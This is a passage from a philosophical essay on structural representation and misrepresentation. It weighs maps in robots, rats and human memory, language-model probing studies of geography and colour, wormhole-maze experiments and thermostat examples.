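- *Causal sensitivity*: do the relations among the internal states affect later processing? Neurons might differ slightly in colour, and the differences might match something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to them.
- *Success relevance*: does the system's success depend on how well those relations match the domain? The distances between patterns in a frog's brain could by chance match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this would do nothing to explain how the frog gets fed.

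The spelling network shows why we need both tests. Its later layers may well use the distances between name patterns to fill in missing letters. If so, it passes the first test, but it still fails the second for geography. Conversely, a layer could contain an excellent map of the region and still fail the first test because later layers ignore the map.

As evidence of causal sensitivity, Williams cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. When a language model moved from "Poland" to "Warsaw", certain layers added a vector (a list of numbers) to the activation pattern. The researchers extracted this vector and added it to the model's activations for other countries. The model then produced "Beijing" for China and "Mogadishu" for Somalia. The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. The model would be responding to a relation between two patterns only if it worked out the difference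 between its patterns for France and Paris and applied the same difference to Poland. Williams calls this further supposition somewhat speculative.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues bears more directly on success. They fitted readouts for latitude and longitude to the activations of two language models. Then they pushed the activations for each city towards or away from the pattern that the readout mapped to the city's true coordinates. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the country a city is in, while pushing them closer helped only a little, which Chen and colleagues suggest is because the models were already near their best. We would expect this of a map near the top of the robot's curve, where a better match can improve success only slightly and a worse one can reduce it a lot.

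The result is suggestive but doesn't settle whether the models rely on a map. Williams notes that the models were trained only to predict text, so their success should be measured by how probable their answers are as text, not by whether the answers are true. The task is also a weak test of reliance on relations, because a model might only need a city's point to fall in the right region of activation space to name its country, and the distances between cities might not matter. Asking which of two cities is closer to a third would be a better test. Any experiment of this kind also needs control pushes of the same size in directions unrelated to geography, in case large pushes disrupt the layer whatever their direction.

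### Maps that never work

A map that always leads to failure seems like the clearest case of misrepresentation, but if representing depends on success, such a map should represent nothing. Suppose a robot plans its trips with the earlier map, which shows the twenty towns in reverse order, and so always sets off in the wrong direction.

This is not a problem on Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's account, because a robot's success can depend on a match that the robot lacks. This robot always fails because its map is backwards, and it would always arrive if we turned the map around, so its success depends on the match as much as any other robot's does.

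A system relies on similarity only if its success rises with similarity. It isn't enough that some change to its activations would produce the right answers. Someone might find activations that make even a random network output the correct driving times, but these activations needn't resemble the region, and making them resemble it more closely wouldn't generally make the outputs more accurate.

The objection is harder for Shea to answer because his account requires some past success, but that success can belong to the mechanism that made the map. Discussing Millikan, Shea explains that a bee dance at an angle no bee has ever used still has content, because it falls under the rule that made earlier dances useful. The same reasoning covers a robot that explores and maps sites. It may have worked well at a hundred sites before a faulty compass makes it swap east and west on its map of the next.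 The new map has never led to a successful delivery, but it comes from a process with a good record, so we can say that it misrepresents the site.

If the robot's map-building process has never worked anywhere, Shea's theory implies that its maps have no content, because there is no past success to compare them with, at least unless an engineer's design supplies the standard. That seems correct for a network whose training failed. It is harder to accept for a network whose later layers can calculate routes from distances but which has never received a decent map. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's account handles this case better, since a decent map would make the network succeed.

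### Useful and wrong

Cummins objects that theories on which use determines content lose his distinction between accuracy and effectiveness. He thinks error is possible only if content is independent of use.

The charge doesn't succeed against Gładziejewski and Miłkowski. They treat similarity and success as separate variables, and they have to, because one couldn't cause the other if they were the same thing. In the robot's table, for example, a map with a score of 0.8 is less accurate than a perfect one but works equally well.

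This problem is more serious for Shea, because he uses success to choose the mapping that gives a map its content. A robot working near a quarry might have a map that puts the edge 4 units away when it is really 5 m away, so that the robot always brakes in good time. If the robot uses this number only for braking, we can explain its success in two ways. We would like to say that the map is wrong by a metre and that the error keeps the robot safe, but we could equally say that "4" stands for 5 m and that the map is right.

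We can decide between them if the map has a second use. Suppose the robot also uses it to cut fencing to reach the edge, at one metre per unit. The fence will be a metre short, which gives us a reason to call the map wrong even though the error is useful for braking. Shea accepts that such a useful error can't arise in simple systems with only one route to behaviour. He does allow frequent false alarms, like those of Cummins's field mouse, if the habit survived because of the occasions when the danger was real. So Cummins's objection has some force against Shea where a map has a single use, and less where many later processes use it.

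### When the world changes

A map can also remain a map after its environment changes completely. Suppose workers rebuild a maze so thoroughly that the rat's map matches it only at chance level. The rat keeps using the map and fails to find food. If a map had to be currently useful to count as a map, this one would have stopped being a map when the workers rebuilt the maze, even though nothing in the rat's brain had changed.

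Neither account has this consequence. For Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, the rat still relies on similarity, because a map that fitted the new maze would lead it to the food. For Shea, the map got its content from past successes, which rebuilding the maze doesn't undo. A historian could still use the map as an accurate record of the old maze, but it is wrong for the rat, which is using it to find food today.

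Real rats might avoid the error. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski note that rats are good at building and storing separate maps for separate mazes. A rat in a sufficiently strange maze might therefore start a new map and leave the old one unused, in which case the old map would not mislead it.

If the workers demolish the maze without replacing it, the two accounts disagree. No improvement to the map would make the rat more successful, because there is no food to find. Woodward's condition only has to be met in *some* circumstances, so Gładziejewski and Miłkowski could appeal to circumstances in which the maze is still standing. But they would need a reason to choose that maze over any other that the rat might have lived in. The rat's history provides a reason, because the rat learned its map in that maze and found food there.

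Further training can stop a network from relying on a structural similarity without removing the similarity. Suppose engineers retrain a route-planning network to complete half-erased names, and its later layers gradually stop using the distances between towns. The earlier layer may keep the old layout for a long time because nothing in the new task disturbs it. By the end of the retraining, that layer no longer represents the roads, though it may match them as well as it did at the start.

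## A bad map of one domain or a good map of another

The gazetteer network's layout fits the roads badly, but it fits the faulty gazetteer perfectly. In both the layout and the gazetteer, Corby is closer to Ashby than Norton is. So we could call the layout an accurate map of the gazetteer, rather than a wrong map of the region, and say that the network has no map of the region.

Sometimes a verdict like this is correct. Suppose the spacing of towns on a railway poster represents travel times. Two towns 50 km apart on a fast line may be closer together on the poster than two towns 30 km apart on a slow one. The spacing matches the distances on the ground poorly, but it doesn't misrepresent them, because it doesn't represent distances at all.

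### The best-fit argument

If we could always change the domain in this way, there would be no such thing as error:

1. A vehicle represents whichever domain it matches best.
2. For any vehicle, there is some domain that it matches perfectly.
3. So a vehicle that matches a domain imperfectly represents something else.
4. So no vehicle misrepresents anything.

The second premise follows from Newman's objection if any list of pairs counts as a relation. But there is often a better match even under a stricter definition of a relation. Information about the roads reached the gazetteer network through a surveyor's notes, a book and a set of training examples. If a mistake enters at one stage and the later stages copy it, the network will match those later stages better than it matches the roads.

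The same difficulty arises for a single state, such as the vector for horses that also becomes active for a cow at night. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*. Landau and Keren point out that such a state in a brain could even represent something in the causal chain between the animal and the state, such as a pattern of light on the retina.

### Ways to block the argument

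Cummins would reject the first premise, because on his view something fixes the target independently of the match. That helps only if we can say what the target is, and the gazetteer network's history traces back to both the roads and the book, so it doesn't settle which one is the target.

Task success can sometimes decide between them. Suppose the network learned from the gazetteers of fifty counties, of which only ours has a mistake, and that it plans deliveries. Its routes usually work because its layouts match the roads. The layouts also match the gazetteers, but that helps a driver only where the gazetteers are right. On Shea's theory, the layouts therefore represent the roads, and the layout for our county is wrong. If the network's task were instead to answer questions about the gazetteers, matching them would explain its success, and the same layout would be accurate.

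We could also limit which domains are eligible. Isaac requires that we accept the relations before looking for a match. This excludes contrived rivals such as the numbered coffee cups and "the region exactly as the network has it", but not a serious rival like the gazetteer, which existed before the network and helped to cause its layout. A stricter rule that allowed only physical surroundings would exclude the gazetteer, but it would also exclude spelling, which is the right domain for the spelling network.

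Changing the domain may not remove the error. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a blog post about their paper of the same name, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that a good theory of content for neural networks should explain how error is possible and help us predict what happens when we intervene. If we say that the gazetteer network accurately represents the book, we can still predict every route it chooses. But to explain why the deliveries arrive late, we have to compare the book with the roads, so we have only moved the error from the network to the book.

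### Word statistics as a rival domain

This problem arises everywhere in language models, because a model trained only on text learns about the world through what people write. Williams describes two alternatives to the claim that such a model represents colours or places. The match between the model's internal structure and the world could be a coincidence. Or the model could rely on a match with the statistics of words, and match the world only because those statistics do. For this, the model would only need internal structures that capture how certain groups of words go together, without memorising its training texts.

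Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how word statistics could produce such a match. They begin with simple models that learn only how often pairs of words occur near each other. For words such as the names of months, they assume that

P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · C(d(i, j)).

P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j together, P(i) and P(j) are the probabilities of each word, and d(i, j) is the interval between the two months. C depends only on that interval. From this, Karkada and colleagues prove that the learned coordinates are waves. The largest pair of coordinates for month m is proportional to

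(cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12)),

which puts the twelve months on a circle in calendar order. Similar reasoning gives an open curve for historical years and a gradual variation across the map for US states. They found the predicted shapes in large language models as well as in the simple ones. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, including those of the chords in Bach's chorales.

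The circle remained even when Karkada and colleagues deleted all the counts of months occurring with other months. Many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse, so the time of year affects co-occurrence counts throughout the vocabulary.

We can derive the circle from word counts without mentioning the seasons, so finding a circle in a model is no evidence that the model represents anything beyond words. But the seasons cause this pattern in the counts, so the model does have an indirect causal connection to them. To decide whether the model represents words or seasons, we need cases where the two differ.

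Suppose a network learns to predict the text of a local newspaper. The paper often mentions Ashby and Corby together because their football teams are rivals, though they are the farthest apart of the towns it covers.

| Pair | Distance | Articles naming both | Distance in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby–Norton | 30 km | 60 | 0.4 |
| Norton–Corby | 40 km | 30 | 0.5 |
| Ashby–Corby | 50 km | 90 | 0.3 |

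The distances between towns in the layer correlate with those on the ground at −0.5. They fit the article counts perfectly, with two towns 0.1 closer for every 30 extra articles that mention both. The layer could be a bad map of the region or a good record of which towns the paper mentions together.

### When the capital moves

In Williams's example, Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people hear about it for a while. Most go on writing "Warsaw", and the model still answers "Warsaw" too. The example shows how the verdict can depend on the task. The last row of the table adds a later stage, when writers have switched to "Kraków".

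| Stage | "Warsaw" as a prediction of text | "Warsaw" as an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the move | right | right |
| After the move, while texts lag behind | right | wrong |
| After texts catch up | wrong | wrong |

Nothing inside the model changes between the rows. While the texts are out of date, the model succeeds if its task is to predict them and fails if its task is to name the current capital.

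Williams, following Shea, uses training to determine what the task is. In pretraining, a learning algorithm compares the model's guess about the next word with the word that follows in the text, and adjusts the model to improve its guesses. The algorithm rewards the most common continuation even if it is false. Many models then go through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Reviewers compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further adjustments to the model. Reviewers may have instructions to prefer honest and helpful answers, so Williams argues that this stage favours true answers because they are true. So while the texts are out of date, "Warsaw" is the right answer for a model with only pretraining but the wrong one for a model with the later training.

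Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) reach much the same conclusion. They distinguish a model's immediate function, which is always to predict the next word, from further functions it serves by doing so, such as stating facts. Feedback that rewards truthfulness can give a model a further function. More tentatively, they suggest that prediction alone might be enough in a game, where the best way to predict legal moves is to keep track of the board.

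Feedback, though, adds another domain that the model might represent, which is reviewers' beliefs. A reviewer who hasn't heard about Kraków will prefer "Warsaw", so the model may match reviewers' beliefs better than it matches the facts. A defender of Williams could answer that reviewers mostly approve of true answers and often check them, so truth helps explain their approval, much as flies help explain why frogs snap at small dark things. This answer works well for capitals but less well for subjects on which most reviewers share the same mistake.

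We also can't infer what a model's internal states represent from its overall task, as Williams stresses. A model that only predicts text might use a map of the actual capitals. To predict what someone who is bad at geography would write, for example, it could start from the true capital and work out a likely mistake. After the move to Kraków, this model's internal map would be wrong even where "Warsaw" was an excellent prediction. Conversely, a model trained with feedback might give true answers using only word associations.

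### What colour words match

Colour has been the main test case, because researchers have measured how similar colours look to people. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, used a survey in which 51 English speakers named 330 colour chips. They placed the chips in CIELAB, a standard colour space with scales for lightness, red to green, and blue to yellow. The distance between two colours in this space roughly matches how different they look. For each of the 18 most common colour words, they averaged the positions of the chips that people had given that name.

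They then recorded activation patterns for the same words in three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, and compared the two spaces in two ways. One was RSA with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, and the other was a linear readout that predicted the chips' positions in CIELAB. They scored the readout by the share of variation it explained on held-out chips, minus the share it explained after they had shuffled the colours. For comparison, they did the same with two simpler sources: fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, and statistics of which words occur within three words of each colour term. The table shows results for the best layer of two of the models when the colour words appeared in matched sentences.

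| Source | Kendall's τ | Readout score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| fastText | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Statistics of neighbouring words | 0.17 | 0.71 |

A τ of 0.24 means that the two spaces agree on about 62% of comparisons between pairs, where chance would give 50%. The match is weak, but all four values of τ were significantly above zero, and the match disappeared when Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours. The simpler sources do almost as well as the language models, so word statistics alone can produce much of the match.

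Colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched CIELAB less well. We would expect this if the models represent how people use the words, but also if they represent colours and these phrases introduced errors, as the faulty gazetteer did in the network trained on it.

Later studies found that the match depends heavily on the kind of colour name. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro (2023), in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, collected 953,522 colours that internet users had named, often fancifully. The match with colour space was low overall and fell as the names became more subjective. Yet the models were surprisingly good at choosing the right comparison between two names, for example that "rotten meat red" is darker than "ripe red pepper". So a model can have usable information about how colours relate even when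 its layout of colour names fits colour space poorly.

CIELAB may also be the wrong standard. *Constructive Approach to Bidirectional Influence between Qualia Structure and Language Emergence* (2024) describes work by Kawakita and colleagues, who asked about 700 people to judge the similarity of 93 colours. GPT-3.5 matched these judgements better than CIELAB did. A model could therefore differ from CIELAB partly because CIELAB doesn't fully match how people see colour.

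In the most recent study, *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) used CKA to compare six newer models with CIELAB. For everyday English colour names, the match peaked in the early layers and fell by about 80% by the last layer. Names containing a basic colour word, such as "bright red", peaked at 0.31 to 0.41, compared with 0.07 to 0.10 for names like "dull teal". Last-layer scores rose when Loyola and colleagues cut the sample to 122 names, which is a reason for caution, because chance inflates CKA when there are few items.

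Loyola and colleagues also compared the layouts for the same colours in different languages. At the input, these layouts agreed with each other at 0.56 to 0.71, far better than any of them agreed with CIELAB. They conclude that the models have learned how languages name colours rather than how colours look.

That may be right, but the evidence is indirect. Loyola and colleagues measured how well the models match CIELAB and how well the languages match each other, but not how well the models match word statistics. A poor fit with one domain doesn't establish a good fit with another. Even a good fit with word statistics wouldn't show what the models rely on, and Loyola and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't intervene on the models to find out.

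### Pulling the two domains apart

Williams proposes an experiment that could decide between the two domains, using cases where the facts and the word statistics differ. For example, "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with the capital, "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with the capital, "Abuja". We adjust a layer to fit the actual capitals better, separately adjust it to fit the word statistics better, and compare how much each change improves the model's performance. Better performance means better text prediction for a model with only pretraining, and more true answers for a model with feedback training.

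In the newspaper network, the later layers might use the distance between two towns' points to predict whether an article that mentions one town will soon mention the other. Moving the three points to match the terrain would then make the network worse at predicting the paper. But the later layers might instead treat the points as positions, at 100 km per unit, and use them to complete sentences such as "The drive from Ashby to Corby is". The network would then predict 30 km where the paper prints 50 km, and moving the points to match the terrain would correct the error. The layer and the task of predicting text are the same in both cases, but the layer is a good record of which towns the paper mentions together in the first case and a bad map of the region in the second.

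This layer already fits the article counts perfectly, so the experiment can't improve that fit. The fairest approach would be to scramble the layer first and then move it towards each domain by the same amount.

Nobody seems to have done exactly this with a large model. Chen and colleagues pushed a model's representations of cities towards or away from their true coordinates, but Williams notes that they didn't compare this with pushes towards a rival domain such as word statistics.

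Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, come close in a different way. They cite earlier work in which models named Toronto as the capital of Canada because the two words often occur together. To study this problem under controlled conditions, they invented countries, capitals and the animals that the cities are famous for, and taught these to existing models with two kinds of text. *Narrative* text stated each fact directly, as in "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." *Referencing* text linked the names only through a temporary label. For example, it might label three cities red, green and blue, then say that the capital of a certain country is green. This way, the country's name occurred no more often with its capital's name than with the names of the other cities.

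These are the percentages of correct answers from one model, LLaMA 3 8B.

| Question | Narrative text | Referencing text |
|---|---|---|
| Direct ("Which animal is Copperton famous for?") | 100 | 100 |
| Multiple choice | 58.2 | 98.8 |
| Reversed ("Which city is famous for its lion?") | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Two steps (the animal of Andoria's capital) | 38.8 | 92.5 |

Direct questions can't distinguish the two versions of the model, but the other questions can. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models trained on narratives were about as likely to produce "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as they were when "not" was removed. That suggests the models had learned an association between the names but little about how the two are related.

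They then reset the weights in some layers to their values before this training. After narrative training, the direct answers depended mainly on the middle layers. The multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third of the layers, whichever text the model had learned from. A single model can therefore contain both kinds of structure, so it may be a mistake to ask whether "the model" represents words or facts.

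The experiment doesn't quite test text against the world, because Andoria doesn't exist. The only facts about it are the ones in the training texts, so the texts can't be out of date. Resetting a layer also removes what it has learned, whereas Williams's experiment would reshape the layer to fit one domain or the other.

A similar experiment on colour could use "black" and "white", which often occur together although they are opposites in lightness. If a layer put the two words close together, researchers could move them apart and see whether the model became better at judging which of two colours is lighter, or only worse at predicting phrases like "black and white". Both could happen, because different later layers may use the same two points differently. The points would then be an accurate map of word use for one part of the network and a wrong map of colour for another.

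## When only part of the structure fails

A structure can also match a single domain in only some respects. The usual diagram of an underground railway correctly shows which stations each line joins and in what order. Its distances are far off, because designers spread out the crowded centre and squeeze the suburbs together. The diagram represents the connections accurately but doesn't represent the distances at all, so few people would call it a bad map of the city's distances.

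### Wrong distances and missing distances

Suppose four stations lie along one line.

| Stretch | On the ground | On the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| W–X | 0.4 km | 2 cm |
| X–Y | 0.4 km | 2 cm |
| Y–Z | 6 km | 2 cm |

A passenger who counts stops on the diagram will get off at the right station. But suppose a tourist walks from X to Y in five minutes, then sets off on foot for Z because the gap on the diagram looks the same. That walk will take over an hour. We blame the tourist rather than the diagram, because by convention the spacing doesn't represent distance.

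A network has no such convention. If a layer encodes the stations as four evenly spaced points, we have to look at what later layers do with the spacing. If they only use the points to name the next stop, the even spacing isn't an error. If they compute walking times from the spacing, the points misrepresent the stations as equally far apart.

Shea (2023), in *Organized representations forming a computationally useful processing structure*, draws a similar line. He defines a structural representation as one in which a relation between vehicles itself represents a relation between the things they stand for. The rat's place cells qualify, but bee dances don't, because no bee compares one dance with another. Shea calls the dances "organized" instead, because similar dances stand for similar distances.

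So when a relation in a vehicle looks wrong, we should ask whether anything downstream uses it as carrying that information. We can test this by moving the point for Z farther from Y and leaving everything else alone. If no output changes, nothing downstream uses that distance. If it is used as a distance, walking times to Z should go up and the name of the next stop should stay the same.

We need this further check because a network can respond to the distance between two points without using it as a distance. If the points for two stations are very close together, noise may lead later layers to confuse the stations, and moving the points apart will stop the mistakes. The spacing then matters only because it lets later layers tell the stations apart.

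The test also distinguishes a harmless error from no error. Map P put the last of four towns too far away. If a passenger mostly uses the map to find the next stop and occasionally to estimate fuel, it has a distance error that is usually harmless, but if nobody ever uses its distances, it has no distance error. If an engineer later adds a component that uses them, the map will then have a distance error even though the map itself hasn't changed.

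### Regions and scales

A robot's map might be accurate for the north of a site and scrambled for the south. If the robot plans routes in both halves by the same procedure, the map misrepresents the south, however poor the match there, because the procedure gives a distance on the map the same meaning everywhere. If the robot instead treats the south as unexplored and follows walls there, it doesn't use the stored points for the south and has no map of that half. A similarity score for the southern half would be the same in both cases.

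A map can also be right at one scale and wrong at another. Suppose someone knows three places in an old town and three in a new town across the river, which have 15 distances between them. They remember the layout of each town perfectly, but remember the new town as rotated by 90° about its centre. The six distances within the towns are still exact, but all nine across the river may be wrong. This person will find their way around either town but get lost going from one to the other.

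A map can also be right at large scale and wrong in its details. A decorative map might put every town in the right place but fill each with invented streets. It misrepresents the real streets if travellers use it to find their way through the towns, but doesn't represent them at all if everyone takes the drawn streets for ornament. The large-scale layout is accurate in both cases.

### Human memories that fit no map

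People's memories of places often fail in part. In *Distortions in Cognitive Maps*, the psychologist Barbara Tversky (1992) reviewed research on judgements of distance and direction and concluded that the distortions are systematic rather than random. They come from the ways people organise what they remember, for instance by grouping places or using some as reference points.

Sometimes the distorted judgements can't all be true. In 1983, the psychologists Moar and Bower reported that residents of Cambridge, England, remembered the angles between familiar streets as closer to right angles than they are. For three streets that form a triangle, the remembered angles added up to more than 180°. Suppose the true angles are 50°, 60° and 70°, and someone remembers each as 15° closer to 90°. The remembered angles are then 65°, 75° and 85°. A triangle on a flat map could have any one of these angles,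 but not all three, because they add up to 225°.

Remembered distances can conflict as well. *Spatial memory distortions for the shapes of walked paths* cites studies in which people's memories of familiar layouts broke the triangle inequality, the rule that the straight line from A to C can't be longer than the route through B.

The gazetteer network's errors all fit one wrong layout, which was a reason to say that it has a map. The Cambridge residents' errors fit no layout, but the residents still seem to represent their streets in some way. They might represent each junction separately, and somewhat inaccurately, without representing how the junctions fit together.

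### Mazes with wormholes

Researchers can investigate what people store by putting them in a place that no map can fit. McAvan and McNamara (2026), in *Mental Representations of Impossible Non-Euclidean Environments*, compare this to programmers trying to break their own software to find the rare cases it can't handle.

Warren, Rothman and colleagues, in *Wormholes in virtual space*, used the method to compare three hypotheses about spatial knowledge:

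- A *Euclidean map* gives every place a position in one consistent set of coordinates.
- A *topological graph* records only which paths connect which places.
- A *labelled graph* adds a rough length to each path and a rough angle to each junction, but has no overall coordinates.

In their first experiment, 39 people wore headsets and walked around a real room while they saw a virtual hedge maze, 11 metres on each side. For 20 of them, the maze had two "wormholes". When they passed an invisible point in a corridor, the software instantly moved them 6 or 10 metres to another part of the maze and turned the scene by 90°. The views at both ends matched, so people couldn't see the jump. The other 19 learned the same maze without wormholes. Another 13 people failed to learn their maze in time and dropped out, so the results come from fairly good navigators.

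Participants explored for eight minutes and then learned to walk from a home location to each of eight objects. The direct paths from home avoided the wormholes, so everyone had the information needed to place the objects correctly on a map. About half of each group then had to find routes between objects within the maze. For the others, the hedges vanished when they reached a starting object, and they had to walk straight to where they thought another object was.

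If people build a Euclidean map, these shortcuts should be much the same in both mazes. If they build only a topological graph, they should set off in all directions and not prefer shorter routes. If they build a labelled graph, the wormholes should shift their shortcuts towards where the object would be if they reached it through the nearest wormhole.

The results fitted the labelled graph best. People preferred the shorter routes through wormholes, and their shortcuts were off by 37° and 41° on average, close to the 45° that Warren and colleagues expected from the wormholes. Objects near a wormhole also shifted relative to their neighbours. These shifts opened gaps in the remembered layout in 86% of cases, folded it over in 91%, and reversed the order of objects in 66%. Warren and colleagues calculated that the data favoured the labelled graph over the Euclidean map by more than 100 to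 1.

Evidence from an ordinary environment also counts against the purely topological graph. In *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, Chrastil and Warren (2014) found that people typically took the shortest route to a target, even when longer routes were topologically equivalent. The routes they took most often were ones they had not travelled while learning, so they weren't just repeating memorised walks.

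### A distorted map or a graph

A person with a labelled graph can still take shortcuts by adding up the lengths and turns along a remembered path. If the path goes through a wormhole, the total will point in the wrong direction even if every remembered length and angle is right. On this reading, the participants had no map of the whole maze, so their error came from adding up the steps rather than from a wrong map.

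*Metric information in cognitive maps* defends the other reading, on which people have a Euclidean map that is systematically distorted. It starts from a labelled graph and looks for the positions on a flat surface that best fit the graph's lengths and angles. No flat layout can fit the maze exactly, so any such map contains what Cummins calls a forced error. The best-fitting map still predicted Warren and colleagues' data as well as the graph did. The paper also notes that only one participant in fifty reported noticing anything odd about the space.

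The three imaginary towns show how the readings differ. Suppose someone remembers the winding road from Ashby to Corby as 80 km instead of 50. No three points can be 30, 40 and 80 km apart, because 30 and 40 add up to only 70. The flat layout with the smallest total squared error puts the towns in a straight line.

| Road | True length | Labelled graph | Distorted map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby–Norton | 30 km | 30 km | 33.3 km |
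| Norton–Corby | 40 km | 40 km | 43.3 km |
| Ashby–Corby | 50 km | 80 km | 76.7 km |

The graph has one large error and two correct lengths. The map spreads the conflict over all three roads, so each of its lengths is wrong. We could in principle tell the two apart by asking about the road from Ashby to Norton, but a difference of 3 km would be easy to miss in human data. Warren and colleagues report that the directions people estimate from memory typically vary by around 30°, which may partly explain why both models can fit the same shortcuts.

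Later studies tend to support judging each relation separately. *Pointing Errors in Non-Metric Virtual Environments* (Glennerster, 2020) compared two models of how people point to objects in mazes with wormholes. One model used a single distorted layout. The other also let regions rotate independently, and it fitted the data better. If this model is right, people can be fairly accurate within a region without having a consistent view of how regions relate.

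Muryy and Glennerster (2021), in *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments*, found that people could usually take the shortest route between remembered objects even in impossible mazes. An earlier study had shown that people pointed in grossly wrong directions in such mazes. So they knew enough about the connections to find their way, even though they didn't know the directions well enough to point accurately. Habit may account for some of their success, because their choices at junctions in the impossible mazes depended more on whether a turn had led to a target before than on which way was shortest.

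Peer, Brunec and colleagues suggest in *Structuring Knowledge with Cognitive Maps and Cognitive Graphs* that the same person can have both maps and graphs, and rely on one or the other depending on the environment and the task. That person could then misrepresent the layout of one neighbourhood and have no representation of the layout of another.

### The scrambled thermostat

A system's states may each carry information even when no relation among them matches the domain. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski illustrate this with a thermostat, in which a strip made of two metals bends as the room warms, and the bend controls the furnace. Normally the strip's shape at 33° is closer to its shape at 34° than to its shape at 17°. Suppose someone alters the strip so that its shape at 33° is closer to its shape at 17° than to its shape at 34°. The invented numbers below give the amount of bend.

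| Temperature | Normal strip | Scrambled strip | Furnace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17° | 1 mm | 2 mm | on |
| 33° | 17 mm | 1 mm | off |
| 34° | 18 mm | 9 mm | off |

The thermostat still works as long as 33° reliably produces its own shape and that shape still turns the furnace off. So its states can indicate the temperature without forming a map of it. In a detector like this, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski conclude, similarity of structure is "epiphenomenal", a by-product that does no work. ("Detector" and "receptor" are philosophers' names for roughly what we have called an indicator.)

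The second requirement is stricter than it looks. Many thermostats have a single contact, which might turn the furnace off whenever the strip bends more than 4 mm. The scrambled strip bends only 1 mm at 33°, so the furnace would keep running. This failure doesn't show that the thermostat relied on a map, because we could fix it without restoring the similarity, by installing a switch with a separate response to each bend.

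The relations would matter if another component used them. Suppose the thermostat also measures how fast the room is warming by subtracting an earlier bend from a later one and counting each millimeter as one degree. When the room goes from 33° to 34°, the scrambled strip moves by 8 mm, and the device registers a rise of eight degrees. The same scrambled relations now misrepresent differences in temperature, because the device uses them to measure those differences.

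Artiga gives the example of a cell in some crickets that fires when it picks up the ultrasound of a hunting bat. Suppose the cell fires 50 times faster when on than when off, and a drug raises this to 100 times. If the cell still turns on only when there is ultrasound, the cricket will escape as often as before. Artiga argues more generally that we could explain a simple detector's success by listing its states, what each corresponds to, and what each causes, without mentioning relations among the states.

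### Are detectors already structural representations?

Several philosophers deny that detectors and maps differ in kind. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, points out that the states of a thermostat's strip vary in proportion to temperature, so relations among the states mirror relations among temperatures. A two-state detector has a simpler structure of the same sort. A car's oil light distinguishes fewer conditions than its fuel gauge, but both are measuring instruments. Morgan concludes, "Receptors just are structural representations."

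Morgan also compares the two theories behind the distinction and thinks their conditions pick out the same things. On Gallistel's account of structural representation, a system must share structure with something in the world, respond causally to it, and use the match to guide behaviour. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of detectors, a state must reliably respond to something and have acquired its job because of that response. The daily clocks in most animals satisfy both accounts, since they follow the cycle of day and night and control behaviour that depends on it. A Somalian cavefish's 47-hour clock satisfies neither, because it doesn't respond to any outside cycle that it guides behaviour towards.

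In *Structural and indicator representations*, Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020) argue from a series of scales. The first has a spring that stretches by 1 cm for each gram. The next stretches only for every 2 grams, the next for every 4, and so on. The last spring moves only once, at 100 kg, so it is just a switch that detects heavy objects. They find no point in the series at which the spring's structure stops resembling weight, and they compare the coarsest spring to a map of Madison, Wisconsin, that shows only the lakes.

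Nirshberg and Shapiro also reply to the scrambled thermostat example. If the middle four cells in a four-by-four grid of brain cells are on, they form a square. The square is no longer visible when the cells are rearranged in a single row, but later processing that uses each cell's original position can still recover it. They suggest that the scrambled strip could likewise have a hidden structure that becomes visible with the right "key".

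The row of cells shows that a structure needn't look like what it represents, but the reply works only if something uses the key. A brain that recovers the square uses relations among the cells, such as which one counts as above which, while a thermostat with a separate response to each bend uses no relations among the bends. Similarly, vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. We could order the calls by how high up each predator usually is, but the monkeys don't use that order. Nirshberg and Shapiro agree that the set of calls is therefore not a structural representation, though they maintain that each call by itself is one.

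In *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, Facchin concedes that the scrambled strip would work but argues that detectors rely on another relation, order in time. Suppose the room is cool, then mild, then hot. If the strip goes through its states for cool, hot and mild in that order, it will be in the state for hot when the room is mild, and the thermostat will malfunction. So every working detector must match its target in time, at least roughly.

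This is true, but it doesn't show that detectors use relations among their states. Putting the strip's states in the wrong order also puts the strip in the wrong state for the current temperature, and that alone explains the failure. A fair test has to leave each state paired with its own temperature, as Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's scrambling does. Maley reports in *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation* that Facchin has since disavowed the argument because he had conflated different types of structural representation.

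Maley takes an intermediate view. He counts a liquid thermometer as a structural representation because the column rises with the temperature, even if nothing compares two readings. But he excludes a device that shows 0° as 12 cm, 1° as 44 cm and 2° as 5 cm. We could order these heights to match the temperatures, but that wouldn't be their order by size. Maley and Shea therefore disagree about the ordinary thermometer. Both would deny that the scrambled strip is a structural representation of temperature, Maley because it bends less at 33° than at 17°, and Shea because the furnace switch doesn't respond to relations among the bends.

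### Using states and using relations

Artiga thinks the two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by "using" a structure. He distinguishes five definitions of structural representation, each more demanding than the last.

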